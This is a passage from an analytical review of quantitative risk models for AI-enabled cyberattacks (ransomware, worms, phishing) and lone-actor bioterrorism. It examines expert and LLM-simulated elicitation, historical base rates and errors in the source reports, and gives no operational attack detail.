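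Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, nine attended and seven answered every question. The team excluded two people who had misunderstood the questions, so the published answers for the three hardest tasks come from five people, three in one discussion group and two in the other. The table gives the averages of their final answers.

| Hardest task the AI can solve, by fastest human time | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
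|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Both groups saw the same material. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an AI that could solve such hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware work involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. For the hardest task, Group A's average implies a gain of 47 percentage points over the baseline, compared with 13 for Group B.

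The discussions may have contributed to the gap between the groups. Before the first discussion, the only high answer came from an expert in Group B, who wrote 75% and lowered it to 30% after hearing the others. When the experts gave their initial answers for the second task, Group A already averaged 43% and Group B 27%. With so few people, this difference could just reflect who was in each group. But if the discussions led each group to a shared position, the pilot provides closer to two independent opinions than five.

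Murray and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the format. Experts had 15 minutes per task, including discussion. Because the tasks came in order of difficulty, some felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Experts also disagreed about whether "can solve" meant once or reliably, and asked how well defended the company was. A more detailed scenario would have settled some of these questions, but not the disagreement about what puzzles reveal.

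### Nine experts and fifty questions

Nine of the 43 experts approached took part in the later Delphi study. They had more time and a fuller description of the attack, and they assessed the scenario with the published baseline, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. In a full round, each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten inputs at five levels of AI capability. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, two bounds and a degree of confidence, for a total of 200 numbers per person. Between the two rounds, the experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, who are forecasters with unusually good records. The process takes weeks or months, and SaferAI used it only for this scenario.

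Many of the disagreements had little to do with AI. When estimating the number of groups, some experts argued that technical skill is not the main obstacle to becoming a ransomware affiliate. LockBit had required new partners to deposit one bitcoin, and a gang needs a reputation before victims will take its threats seriously. Others expected newcomers to work without a gang, using old ransomware code that anyone can obtain. The experts agreed that AI could automate much of the work behind attack attempts, but doubted whether criminals would want to attract more attention from the police. The chance that a victim pays was among the probabilities they disagreed about most, because they could not tell whether an AI good at hacking would also be good at negotiating.

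The experts' estimates varied far more for quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, than for probabilities. The variation in quantities grew as tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues point out that a probability can't exceed 100%, which limits how far apart two experts' estimates can be.

Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, there is also a limit to how much the probabilities can raise the total. The baseline probabilities of the five attack steps that the experts estimated multiply to 11%, so if AI made every step certain, the chance of a successful attack would rise about ninefold. The number of groups, the number of attempts and the dollar amounts have no such limit. They can therefore raise the result the most, and they are also the inputs the experts disagreed about most.

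The experts' stated ranges did not always reflect how uncertain they should have been. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues tested for this by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of their best guesses from the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The expert at 0.08 was almost as confident when far from the average as when close to it. The simulation uses the ranges as stated, so any overconfidence in them carries into the result.

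One expert gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, perhaps without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer at all five levels for one input, which breaks the expected pattern but makes sense if the expert thought the benchmark was irrelevant to that input.

### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, the uplift estimates come from experts simulated by an LLM. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the questions in five roles, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst, and a security expert then checked all the values for implausible ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also produced the Cybench score for late 2025, so the same model supplied both a test result and the estimate of how much the measured capability would help a criminal.

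The modellers wrote a bias into each role. They told the simulated defensive security specialist, for instance, to be conservative about what attackers can do. Some of the disagreement among the simulated experts therefore comes from the modellers' assumptions about how such people differ. Their answers still count as elicited inputs under the sorting rule that favours the models, but they are weaker evidence than answers from nine human specialists.

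SaferAI also had the simulated experts estimate the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared with the human panel's. The two sets of probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average and never more than 15% apart. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates of quantities, by as much as 70%. In the full simulation, the human estimates sometimes produced an increase in total risk more than ten times larger than the simulated experts' estimates did.

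A difference of 70% can become a factor of ten when quantities are multiplied. A value 70% lower is 30% of the original, so the product of two such values is 9% of the original, an 11-fold difference. With three, the difference is 37-fold. The close match on probabilities is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because probabilities have an upper limit and the inputs without one matched poorly. Using different rows for the two panels may also account for part of the gap in the late-2025 results.

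Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated estimates may be systematically too low. The human panel's estimates could equally be too high, since neither set has been checked against real outcomes. For the eight scenarios without a human panel, a quantity that the models exist to estimate could therefore be off by a factor of ten.

The simulated experts' answers for the six probabilities imply that AI gives attackers only modest uplift. The answers are the most likely values from 100,000 simulation runs.

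| Input | Benchmark | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | AI at the top of both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | BountyBench | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Run malicious code | BountyBench | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gain administrator rights | BountyBench | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spread to other machines | Cybench | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypt files and block recovery | Cybench | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim pays | Cybench | 30% | 34% | 30% |

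Multiplying the first five rows by the four unchanged steps gives a chance of a successful attack of about 10% with late-2025 AI and 13% with the more capable system, up from 6.4%. This calculation ignores the ranges, so it shows only the rough size of the effect. Based on these answers, an AI that could solve even the hardest tasks would roughly double a group's success rate.

Two of the six values fall as the AI improves, although Claude was told in the prompts that the better system could do everything the weaker one could. The drop for running malicious code is tiny, but Murray and colleagues found similar reversals in the total risk. They suggest that Claude may have responded to how relevant each task seemed to the attack, or may have judged difficulty better than they did when ranking the tasks. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to raise their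 figures steadily, so a smooth curve from them is weak evidence that they judged each level separately.

### Why AI appears to lower the risk in two scenarios

At the late-2025 level, AI increases the modeled risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss falls below the baseline.

One reason is that the simulated experts thought current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, so they reduced several inputs slightly. If four inputs each fall by 5%, the total falls by 19%. Their opinion is plausible, at least for attackers who are already very good. But they also acknowledged that a top state unit could probably limit these problems, and such a unit could stop using a tool that hindered it.

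The other reason is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ranges they were shown. The baseline ranges often have a long upper tail that raises the mean, so shortening that tail lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

In the ransomware baseline for smaller firms, for example, the number of groups has a most likely value of 10, a range of 1 to 40 and a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but narrows the range to 6 to 16, the mean becomes (6 + 4 × 10 + 16)/6 = 10.3. The expected number of groups falls by 23%, even though the expert's best guess is that AI changes nothing. If the same happened to three inputs, the total would fall by 55%.

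The published uplift is the mean with AI divided by the mean without it. Simulated experts gave the ranges behind the first mean and another source gave those behind the second, so the result combines the effect of AI with a difference in how the two sources express uncertainty. This distortion is visible in two scenarios, but Murray and colleagues found individual inputs falling for the same reasons in three others, where other gains outweighed them. Asking the simulated experts to estimate the baseline as well would remove much of the distortion, since the same habits would then affect both means.

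### What the models can distinguish at the top of the scale

The late-2025 results use scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, from systems tested by October 2025. The BountyBench score was already out of date because the public leaderboard had no results for newer models, and Murray and colleagues expected it to understate the uplift. Their "state of the art" therefore refers to that period, and a later estimate would need newer scores.

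The human panel gave estimates for five Cybench tasks, which rank 3rd, 11th, 24th, 34th and 38th in a list of 42 ordered from easiest to hardest. A system that improves from the 11th task to the 23rd therefore gets the same estimates as before. The modellers call a benchmark saturated when an AI system can reliably solve all of its tasks, but in practice their scale ends at the 38th task, and improvement beyond it doesn't change the estimates.

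In late 2025, scores on Cybench were much closer to the maximum than scores on BountyBench. If a system reaches the maximum on Cybench first, five of the ten inputs will stop changing with further progress, including both parts of the loss per attack. Higher BountyBench scores could still raise the estimates for breaking in, running code and gaining administrator rights, and for the number of groups and attempts.

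Once systems have reached the top of both benchmarks, the model distinguishes them from weaker systems but can't show which of them is more dangerous. It gives the same expected loss for an AI that only just completes the tasks and for one that can carry out a whole intrusion against a well-defended company without help. Its estimate for any top-scoring system rests on one fixed set of answers to the question of what criminals could do with an AI that solves these particular tasks.

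Harder tasks would extend the scale, but experts would first have to answer a new set of questions about them. Using a human panel would mean recruiting specialists again and waiting weeks or months while AI systems continue to improve. LLM-simulated experts are faster, which is an advantage if someone can establish how far off their estimates are.

### The objection that benchmarks do not measure harm

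Every row of these lookup tables depends on an expert's view of what a test implies about crime, because no verifiable data connect the two. For example, the phishing scenario shows the largest uplift of the nine at the late-2025 level, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's ability to write personalised emails and research the recipients. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests those skills. The scores indicate only roughly how advanced the AI is in general, and the experts base the rest of their estimates on what they already believe about such systems.

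Murray and colleagues reply first that other dangerous industries rely on expert judgment where data are missing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has used structured elicitation to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. This precedent justifies asking experts, but it doesn't show that security specialists can infer criminals' behaviour from puzzle results. The split between the two groups in the pilot suggests that they find it hard.

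They also point out that trials comparing attackers with and without AI would measure uplift directly but can test only existing systems. Experts can answer questions about an AI that solves tasks no system has solved yet, so the models can provide a warning before such a system appears. This helps regulators who have to set limits in advance. But the human experts disagreed most about the quantities at the capability levels furthest beyond current systems.

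A better argument for the method is that it exposes disagreements that a single overall judgment would hide. In the pilot, a large difference in risk estimates came from disagreement over whether success at isolated puzzles carries over to messy real operations. Murray and colleagues therefore concluded that more puzzles of the same kind would not help, and that researchers should design tests closer to actual attacks.

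The cyber report presents its figures for relative comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first, rather than as exact inputs to decisions. This is sensible, but the same errors can affect comparisons. A reader who ranked the nine scenarios by uplift would put espionage and attacks on large companies at the bottom, partly because Claude gave narrower ranges than the people who built the baselines. Comparisons within one scenario are safer when the same estimators produced all the figures.

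In an online discussion of the models in 2026, a critic argued that it would be better to show experts everything known about a new AI system and ask them to estimate the yearly damage directly. He doubted that one could learn much from benchmark scores about the likely impact of Claude Mythos Preview, a far more capable system than those the late-2025 results were based on. One of the modellers agreed that relying on just two benchmarks was probably the approach's main limitation. He added that experts had complained that some tasks were irrelevant to the step they were estimating. SaferAI was working on adding other evidence, including simulated company networks and records of real incidents.

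The modeller and the critic disagreed about narrow questions. The modeller said that experts find them easier to answer, and that a single overall question can lead each expert to imagine a different scenario. The critic replied that if experts agree on the steps but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and that using a structure chosen by the modellers hides this disagreement. Both points can be true, and asking one panel for the steps and another for the total would show how much the structure matters. SaferAI hoped to use both approaches but had not yet had the time or money.

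## Cyber models built from past attacks and expert panels: computer worms and phishing

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without further help from the attacker. The most destructive worms come years apart, while criminals attack companies with ransomware every day. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate how much more damage worms would do if AI made them easier to build. Their report, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, covers only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines.

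Halstead and Righetti start from two computer worm attacks in 2017. WannaCry was apparently an attempt by North Korea to raise money, and NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread to companies elsewhere. Both used hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had built and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April of that year. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the hard part of building such a worm is what they call an elite exploit. This is attack code that works on more than 10 million machines, gives the attacker extensive control, and doesn't depend on a user's mistake.

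### Two worms in sixteen years

Two data-damaging worms have each caused at least $1 billion in damage since 2009. Halstead and Righetti divide these two attacks by 16 years to get a chance of around 13% a year for such an attack. They value WannaCry at about $1 billion and NotPetya at about $10 billion, so the average damage is roughly $0.7 billion a year. The table shows how these figures change with one more or one fewer worm.

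| Worms on the list | Number | Yearly rate | Average yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry and NotPetya | 2 | 13% | $0.7 billion |
| NotPetya only | 1 | 6% | $0.6 billion |
| WannaCry only | 1 | 6% | $0.06 billion |
| Both, plus another the size of NotPetya | 3 | 19% | $1.3 billion |
| Both, plus one that costs $100 billion | 3 | 19% | $6.9 billion |

The rate is based on only two worms, so removing either would halve it and adding another would raise it by half. The average damage depends almost entirely on the largest worm on the list.

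The list of past cases could easily have been different. WannaCry only just reaches the $1 billion cut-off, and Halstead and Righetti say they have little confidence in the estimate of its cost. If it really cost $900 million, the list has only one case. EternalRocks was nearly a third. Somebody released this worm a month after the leak, and it used seven of the stolen tools, while WannaCry used two. It carried nothing destructive, and its author shut it down within weeks.

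WannaCry and NotPetya are also not independent cases, since they came from the same leak and struck in the same year. Two worms arriving at random and at a constant rate would fall in the same year only about one time in 16. A modeller who counted leaks, or years with an attack, would have one case and a rate of 6%. Counting years is arguably better here, because the aim is to estimate the chance of at least one attack in a year.

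Even with two independent cases, the rate would be very uncertain. The standard 90% interval for a count of two is 0.36 to 6.3. Over 16 years, that implies a yearly chance of at least one attack between 2% and 33%.

The starting year matters less. Tom Johansmeyer's dataset, the source for the history of worms, lists 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023. Only four damaged data, and the last of these before WannaCry was SirCam in 2001. Starting the count in 2002 would lower the rate from 13% to about 9%. An earlier start would include years when lone hackers regularly launched worms by email, before spam filters and regular software updates made such attacks much harder.

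### What the two worms cost

Published damage figures for worms are poor. Estimates of the SoBig worm's cost presented at one congressional hearing in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion, and Johansmeyer's dataset lists $65 billion. Halstead and Righetti reject most of the published figures and work out their own for the two recent worms.

For NotPetya they found one study with a published method. Crosignani and colleagues (2023) added up the losses that eight companies outside Ukraine had reported, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared firms further down the supply chain with similar unaffected firms and found another $7.3 billion in lost revenue. The total is about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. It leaves out Ukraine, which had three quarters of the infections, but it also counts sales that may have gone to competitors. Adjusting for the missing victims raises the total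 to roughly $17 billion.

Another calculation starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP. Scaling the cost per infected machine by each country's income gives a world total of $2.6 billion. The number of infected machines comes from one anonymous expert at a security vendor, who based it on what he saw while helping several large companies recover. Halstead and Righetti give more weight to the academic study and settle on about $10 billion.

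No comparable study exists for WannaCry. The best guess of $1 billion is extrapolated from English hospitals and specialist clinics, where researchers found about £6 million of damage. Applying NotPetya's cost per machine gives an upper limit of $4 billion. But a footnote gives a range of $4.4 billion to $68 billion, calculated by taking two estimates of the cost to the health service as shares of its budget and applying those shares to the world economy. The total therefore depends heavily on how one scales up the losses of the health service, WannaCry's best-documented victim.

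The model needs the cost of a future worm, so even exact cost figures for WannaCry and NotPetya would be transferred inputs. Halstead and Righetti argue that both attacks could have been much worse. A researcher stopped most of WannaCry's damage after seven hours by triggering an off switch in its code, and NotPetya's makers had aimed it at one country. If WannaCry had kept doubling every 1.2 hours, the damage would have reached $66 billion after six more hours and $3.9 trillion after thirteen. They consider the higher figure too high, because defenders would have reacted and the worm would have run out of new machines to infect.

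They also apply Ukraine's reported losses to the whole world, where a loss of 0.5% of GDP would be $408 billion. They estimate that replacing 5% of the world's computers, the share that a Ukrainian official said NotPetya had destroyed in Ukraine, would cost $25 billion. But their inputs are 100 million computers at $500 each, which comes to $50 billion.

Halstead and Righetti base the upper end of their final range for losses from a worm on hypothetical attacks. Lloyd's, the insurance market, published three scenarios for a worldwide worm, with losses of $85 billion to $193 billion. They take about $150 billion as a rough upper bound and $10 billion as a lower one. But they run the model with a lower bound of $1 billion, and a separate calculation uses a range of $10 billion to $100 billion. If these are 90% ranges of a lognormal distribution, lowering the bound from $10 billion to $1 billion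 cuts the median loss by about two thirds, from $39 billion to $12 billion. The range in the separate calculation gives a median of $32 billion.

### Who would attack, and who could

The 13% doesn't enter the risk model, and serves only as a check on it. The model divides possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to leading states, and multiplies two probabilities for each:

p = probability that the class can launch a worm × probability that at least one member would be willing to

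P(at least one attack in a year) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

The expected yearly damage from the first attack is the second result multiplied by the damage from one worm. Halstead and Righetti leave out later attacks because the first might prompt better defences or imitators. They split the ability to launch a worm into the ability to develop an elite exploit and the ability to do the remaining work. The baseline therefore needs 15 probabilities and one range for damage.

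They answered the probability questions themselves and also put them to a panel of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. In mid-2025, eight experts and 13 superforecasters replied, although two of the experts completed only a shorter version. In a second round that winter, they asked about ability and willingness over a full year, and 13 superforecasters but only four experts took part. The experts were people who were available and easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. Unlike the panel in SaferAI's ransomware study, the respondents never discussed their answers.

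The results in the table come from multiplying the published median answers for each class. They differ somewhat from the results of the full simulation, which draws values from ranges.

| Chance of an attack in a year, without further AI progress | Authors | Experts (4) | Superforecasters (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Individual professional hackers | 0.01% | 0% | 0.03% |
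| Teams of ten, such as criminal groups | 0.1% | 0.03% | 11% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
| Leading states (US, China, Russia) | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
| At least one attack | 4% | 38% | 26% |

The experts' figure is nine times Halstead and Righetti's, and the historical rate lies between them. All agree that leading states could build such a worm, but they disagree about whether any would want to. Halstead and Righetti put that probability at 3%, the superforecasters at 5% and the experts at 35%. The experts' answer implies that a leading state would release a data-damaging worm about every three years, whereas Halstead and Righetti know of one such case, NotPetya, in 26 years. With only four experts, the median is the average of the middle two answers, so it can shift substantially if one expert changes their answer.

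The superforecasters put the chance that at least one team of ten would be willing to attack at 90%, compared with Halstead and Righetti's 4%. Halstead and Righetti reason that organised criminals avoid attacks that would bring the police after them. For this reason, the gang behind Conficker, which infected about 10 million machines in 2008, never used it for a major attack. Halstead and Righetti also estimate the risk from teams by scaling down the risk from lone hackers to reflect the smaller number of teams. This gives 2% to 17% a year, but their final range is only 2% to 5%.

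The estimates of ability are closer together, but this agreement is weak evidence. Where the record was ambiguous, Halstead and Righetti adjusted their own figures to roughly match the survey. All the respondents had also read a 16-page version of the report that left out its estimates.

In the panel's versions of the baseline, none of the 16 inputs is measured. All 15 probabilities are elicited, and the damage range is classed as transferred. The authors' own version draws more on history, since counts of past attacks inform their estimates of willingness, but those counts also come from earlier periods or other kinds of worm.

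### A headline that depends on a hypothetical test

The main estimate is how much expected damage would rise if a study found that AI enabled 25% of individual professional hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. Halstead and Righetti assume that anyone can download the AI system, that it has no safeguards, and that defenders gain nothing from it. Under these assumptions, expected damage from the first worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Within each group of estimators, the 90% range for expected damage spans a factor of 10 to 100.

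This scenario avoids one weakness of SaferAI's method, because respondents don't have to infer what a puzzle score means for real attackers. But nobody has run the study, so the 25% is an assumed input.

It also fits awkwardly into the model, which treats everyone in a class as equally capable. Suppose a modeller enters 25% as the chance that the whole class can develop an exploit, and keeps Halstead and Righetti's 8% for the remaining work and 85% for willingness. The class of individual professionals then has a 1.7% chance of launching a worm in a year. If the 25% and the 8% are instead shares of 10,000 people, the low end of the survey's estimate of the class's size, then 200 people could build a worm. If each had a 1% chance of releasing it that year, the chance of at least one attack would be 87%. Halstead and Righetti concede in a footnote that a separate input for the number of attackers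 might have been better.

The size of the damage probably contributes most to the uncertainty. For leading states, Halstead and Righetti give ranges of 90–100% for ability, 1–5% for willingness, and $1 billion to $150 billion for damage. By the lognormal rule of thumb, damage accounts for about 91% of the spread. It is also the only input they didn't ask the panel about, because they reasoned that it depends more on economics than on knowledge of hacking. Although that is a fair reason to ask different experts, they didn't ask any about damage.

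As a check on the model, the first-round panel also directly estimated the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. The median expert's estimate was about 12% without further AI progress and 41% in the scenario, while the median superforecaster's was 5% and 15%. These estimates don't depend on the model's structure, but they come from the same small group of people.

Questions about total damage from all worms produced much higher figures. The experts' median rose from $15 billion to $67 billion a year, and the superforecasters' from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti call the baseline figures implausible because they are at least ten times the historical average. Very unlikely disasters may explain part of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance to losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which, taking the middle of that range, adds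 about $5.5 billion to the expected annual loss. Even so, the abstract presents the rise to "tens of billions of dollars" as a main result. The ratio between each group's two figures may be more useful than either figure, if the respondents exaggerated both by the same factor.

Halstead and Righetti warn that the sample is small and the evidence fragmentary, and they describe their estimates as order-of-magnitude guides. They also point out that AI has advanced since the survey. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, was far better at developing exploits than earlier systems. They cannot rule out that a version without safeguards would meet the 25% condition, which the median respondents had expected to be met around 2030.

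### Phishing as an example of a method

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026), a white paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, is about the thresholds that AI companies set for their systems' hacking abilities. Its worked example is phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into giving up passwords, money or access.

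Jackson and colleagues find these thresholds poorly connected to evidence. Amazon's, for instance, refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, and Google's to "sufficient uplift" for harm at a severe scale. Neither wording includes a number. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds so that people can tell when a system is approaching one.

The paper proposes using Bayesian networks, the kind of model SaferAI uses, to turn qualitative findings into variables that data can support. Benchmarks, red-team exercises (in which testers play the attacker) and other evaluations would inform the probabilities at the nodes, which modellers would update as evidence came in. The phishing case considers how AI could make messages more convincing, choose and research targets, automate the attackers' infrastructure and increase the number of attacks. It also covers defences that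 use AI.

Jackson and colleagues present their paper as a review of existing thresholds, a modelling method and an illustration of that method. They don't propose a single definitive threshold. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the phishing case as a second estimate of risk beside the $1 billion to $10 billion for worms.

The main estimate from such a network would depend on data measured in one setting and applied to another. An evaluation can measure how convincing test subjects find an AI system's messages, but the network requires an estimate of how many more people would fall for phishing if criminals used the system, after filters and warnings had stopped some of the attacks.

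Even a precise-looking statistic can be consistent with very different levels of risk. Google claims that its email filters catch more than 99.9% of spam, a figure that a modeller might use for phishing. A catch rate of 99.9% lets through one message in 1,000, while 99.95%, which also fits the claim, lets through half as many. If AI-written messages reduced the catch rate from 99.9% to 99.8%, the number of messages reaching people would double, although the filter would seem to work almost as well as before.

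### A few disasters or many attempts

Having many records reduces the chance error that comes with data on only two worms, but it doesn't settle what should count as an attempt. In an invented example, a security company records 100 million phishing messages and 10,000 victims. Chance variation would make the success rate uncertain by less than 2% of its value in either direction. But if half the messages were copies that reached nobody, the rate per delivered message would be twice as high, and more records of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. Rates based on the hundreds of millions of ransomware attempts that vendors count also depend on how an attempt is defined.

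There are few worm cases, but researchers know them in enough detail to argue about causes. The 2017 leak was a kind of natural experiment. It suddenly made powerful exploits available to everyone, and two destructive worms followed within about two months, after years without any. This is good evidence that a lack of such exploits had been the main obstacle to destructive worms.

The same episode counts against the scenario in which AI turns lone hackers into the main danger. Thousands of lone hackers had access to the leaked tools, and some presumably wanted to cause chaos, but states launched both attacks. Even North Korea's team made serious errors in its code. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that the work beyond developing exploits may stop less skilled attackers, although an AI system that could develop exploits would probably help with that work too. They also note that the leaked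 tools were useful for only about three months, until most users had updated their software, so lone hackers might have launched such an attack if they had had more time.

New evidence could also correct a model of phishing sooner than a model of worms. Suppose AI had raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm from 12% to 41%, as the median expert expected in the scenario. A year without such a worm would be only 1.5 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one. It would take six years in a row without one for the evidence to favour the lower figure by ten to one, and 21 years with the superforecasters' figures of 5% and 15%. Phishing statistics could show a threefold rise in victims within months, if the companies collecting them kept the same definitions. They would still not show how much of the rise was due to AI unless somebody recorded which attackers had used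 it.

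## Biological misuse: historical cases, reference classes and panels of forecasters

Tin and colleagues (2022) counted nine deaths from terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. Five of these were caused by anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001. No terrorist has ever started an epidemic, so modellers of that risk have no past disasters to work from, while modellers of computer worms have two.

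Fifty years without a deliberate epidemic still provides some information about the risk. If the true chance were 5% a year, the probability of a run that long would be only 8%. At 1% a year it is about 60%, and at 0.15% it is 93%. The record is therefore evidence against very high estimates, but it barely helps in choosing between 0.15% and 1%. The headline estimates of the main published model of this risk are roughly 0.15% a year without AI and 1% with it.

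Researchers have dealt with gaps in the historical record in two ways. One is to split the risk into steps and find a reference class for each, meaning a set of similar past cases used to estimate how often that step happens. The other is to ask a panel of forecasters for the overall probability.

### Six factors for a lone attacker

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) takes the first approach. Righetti, who also co-wrote the worm model, wrote the report at GovAI. It covers epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are caused by "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who act without direction from a state or an organisation. Because the report leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread between people, Righetti suggests reading its result as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

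The model multiplies six factors:

yearly deaths = people × share able to do the laboratory work × share who overcome the other obstacles × share who try in a given year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could pay for the equipment. The arrows in the table show what changes in his main AI scenario. The last column classifies the no-AI values.

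| Factor | Biology doctorates | STEM graduates | Everyone else | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Transferred, from US degree counts |
| Able to do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | Elicited; assumed for everyone else |
| Overcome the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% | Transferred, from other plots and crimes |
| Try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | Transferred for STEM graduates; otherwise assumed |
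| Attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Assumed |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Transferred, from natural epidemics |

The estimate of the number of people rests on the best data. American universities award about 2,600 relevant doctorates a year. Righetti multiplies this by 16 for the year groups whose skills are still useful, by 0.6 for the share with enough savings, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. He rounds the result, about 87,000 people, up to 100,000, then raises it to 150,000 after comparing it with private sources.

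Estimates of the chance of laboratory success vary widely. Twelve experts consulted by Rose and colleagues (2024) gave highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance and novices 0–5%. Righetti helped survey a larger panel, whose answers implied 11% for people with doctorates and 1% for STEM graduates. He chose 20% and 1%. As a rough check, he also used error rates from surgery and other skilled work, which gave about 13% and 0.02%.

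The third factor covers practical problems outside the laboratory, including the risk of arrest. Righetti consulted a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 45% of the attempts succeeded. Of the 48 individuals who sought biological agents, 10 succeeded. His other reference classes include high-value heists, which mostly succeeded, and plots against US presidents, which mostly failed.

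He then raises the estimate for the two larger groups, reasoning that anyone who has mastered the laboratory work is probably unusually capable. The adjustment is sound, but he gives the new figure as 50% in the text and uses 26% in some places and 33% in others in the tables. Using 50% would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic only from 0.16% to 0.20% without AI, but from 1.1% to 2.0% with it.

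The 20% chance of an epidemic is the hardest factor for readers to check. Righetti multiplies three probabilities (40%, 50% and 80%) to get 16%, then rounds up to 20%. He relies heavily on private conversations with experts and withholds most of the reasoning because it could help an attacker. That is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders have to take his word for a factor that scales the whole result.

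Estimates of deaths per epidemic are based on natural disease, with sources including a study of epidemics since 1600 by Marani and colleagues (2021). Most of the estimates Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. If he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so this factor depends heavily on epidemics larger than any in living memory.

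None of the six factors can be fully estimated from measured values alone. The only measured values are yearly counts of US degrees, which are not enough to calculate a probability. Adding transferred values would let a modeller estimate the number of people, the practical obstacles, the deaths and part of the willingness to attack, but not laboratory success or the chance of an epidemic. In an appendix, Righetti openly describes his overall estimate of every factor as a "subjective judgement".

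### How many people would try

Historical cases matter most for the fourth factor, the share of people who would spend at least a month on such an attack in a given year. The table uses one scale to compare Righetti's sources on people without a doctorate. A person-year is one person observed for one year.

| Basis for the estimate | Person-years per attempt |
|---|---|
| Terrorists who sought biological agents, 1993–2024 | 100 million |
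| Groups that might have wanted an epidemic, 1970–2024 | 450 million |
| Plots to kill US presidents since 1945 | 400 million |
| People with extreme beliefs, times the share who act on such beliefs | 2.1 billion |
| Forecasting panel | 10 million |
| Value in the model for STEM graduates | 33 million |

The first row starts from 13 recorded cases, about half of them involving people with degrees. Few of the terrorists on record wanted to kill on a large scale, so Righetti has to judge how many would have chosen an epidemic if they could have caused one. For the second row, Rose Hadshar, a researcher who helped him, judged the cases one at a time. She found six possible cases and one strong one, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that failed with biological agents and turned to nerve gas. But the cult had too many members working on weapons to count as a lone wolf under Righetti's definition.

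The value in the model is three times the highest rate that Righetti derives from past cases and more than ten times the next highest. Part of this gap appears to come from an error. In his main text, Righetti gives the rate of plots against presidents as 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, but in his appendix he gives it as one per 400 million. The United States has had about 175 million adults on average since 1945, which makes some 14 billion person-years, so the appendix is right and the rate in the main text is about 30 times too high. In the main text, he also gives the rate for two attempts in 30 years among 20 million graduates as two per 200 million person-years, when the correct total is 600 million.

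The appendix ends with a best guess of one attempt per billion person-years, and a range from one per 50 million to one per 5 billion. The model uses one per 33 million, which is outside that range.

Righetti could still defend the higher value, because public records miss many plots. They include about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or one every three years. Some of the specialists he interviewed believed that more than ten people a year intend such an attack. If records of epidemic plots are equally incomplete, one attempt per 33 million is reasonable. The value would then depend mainly on a guess about the missing cases.

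Dividing all three rates of willingness by 12, to match the corrected figure for presidents, would cut the yearly risk from 0.16% to 0.014% without AI, and from 1.1% to 0.09% with it. The ratio between the two risks would stay the same, since the correction applies equally to both.

### What the test result changes

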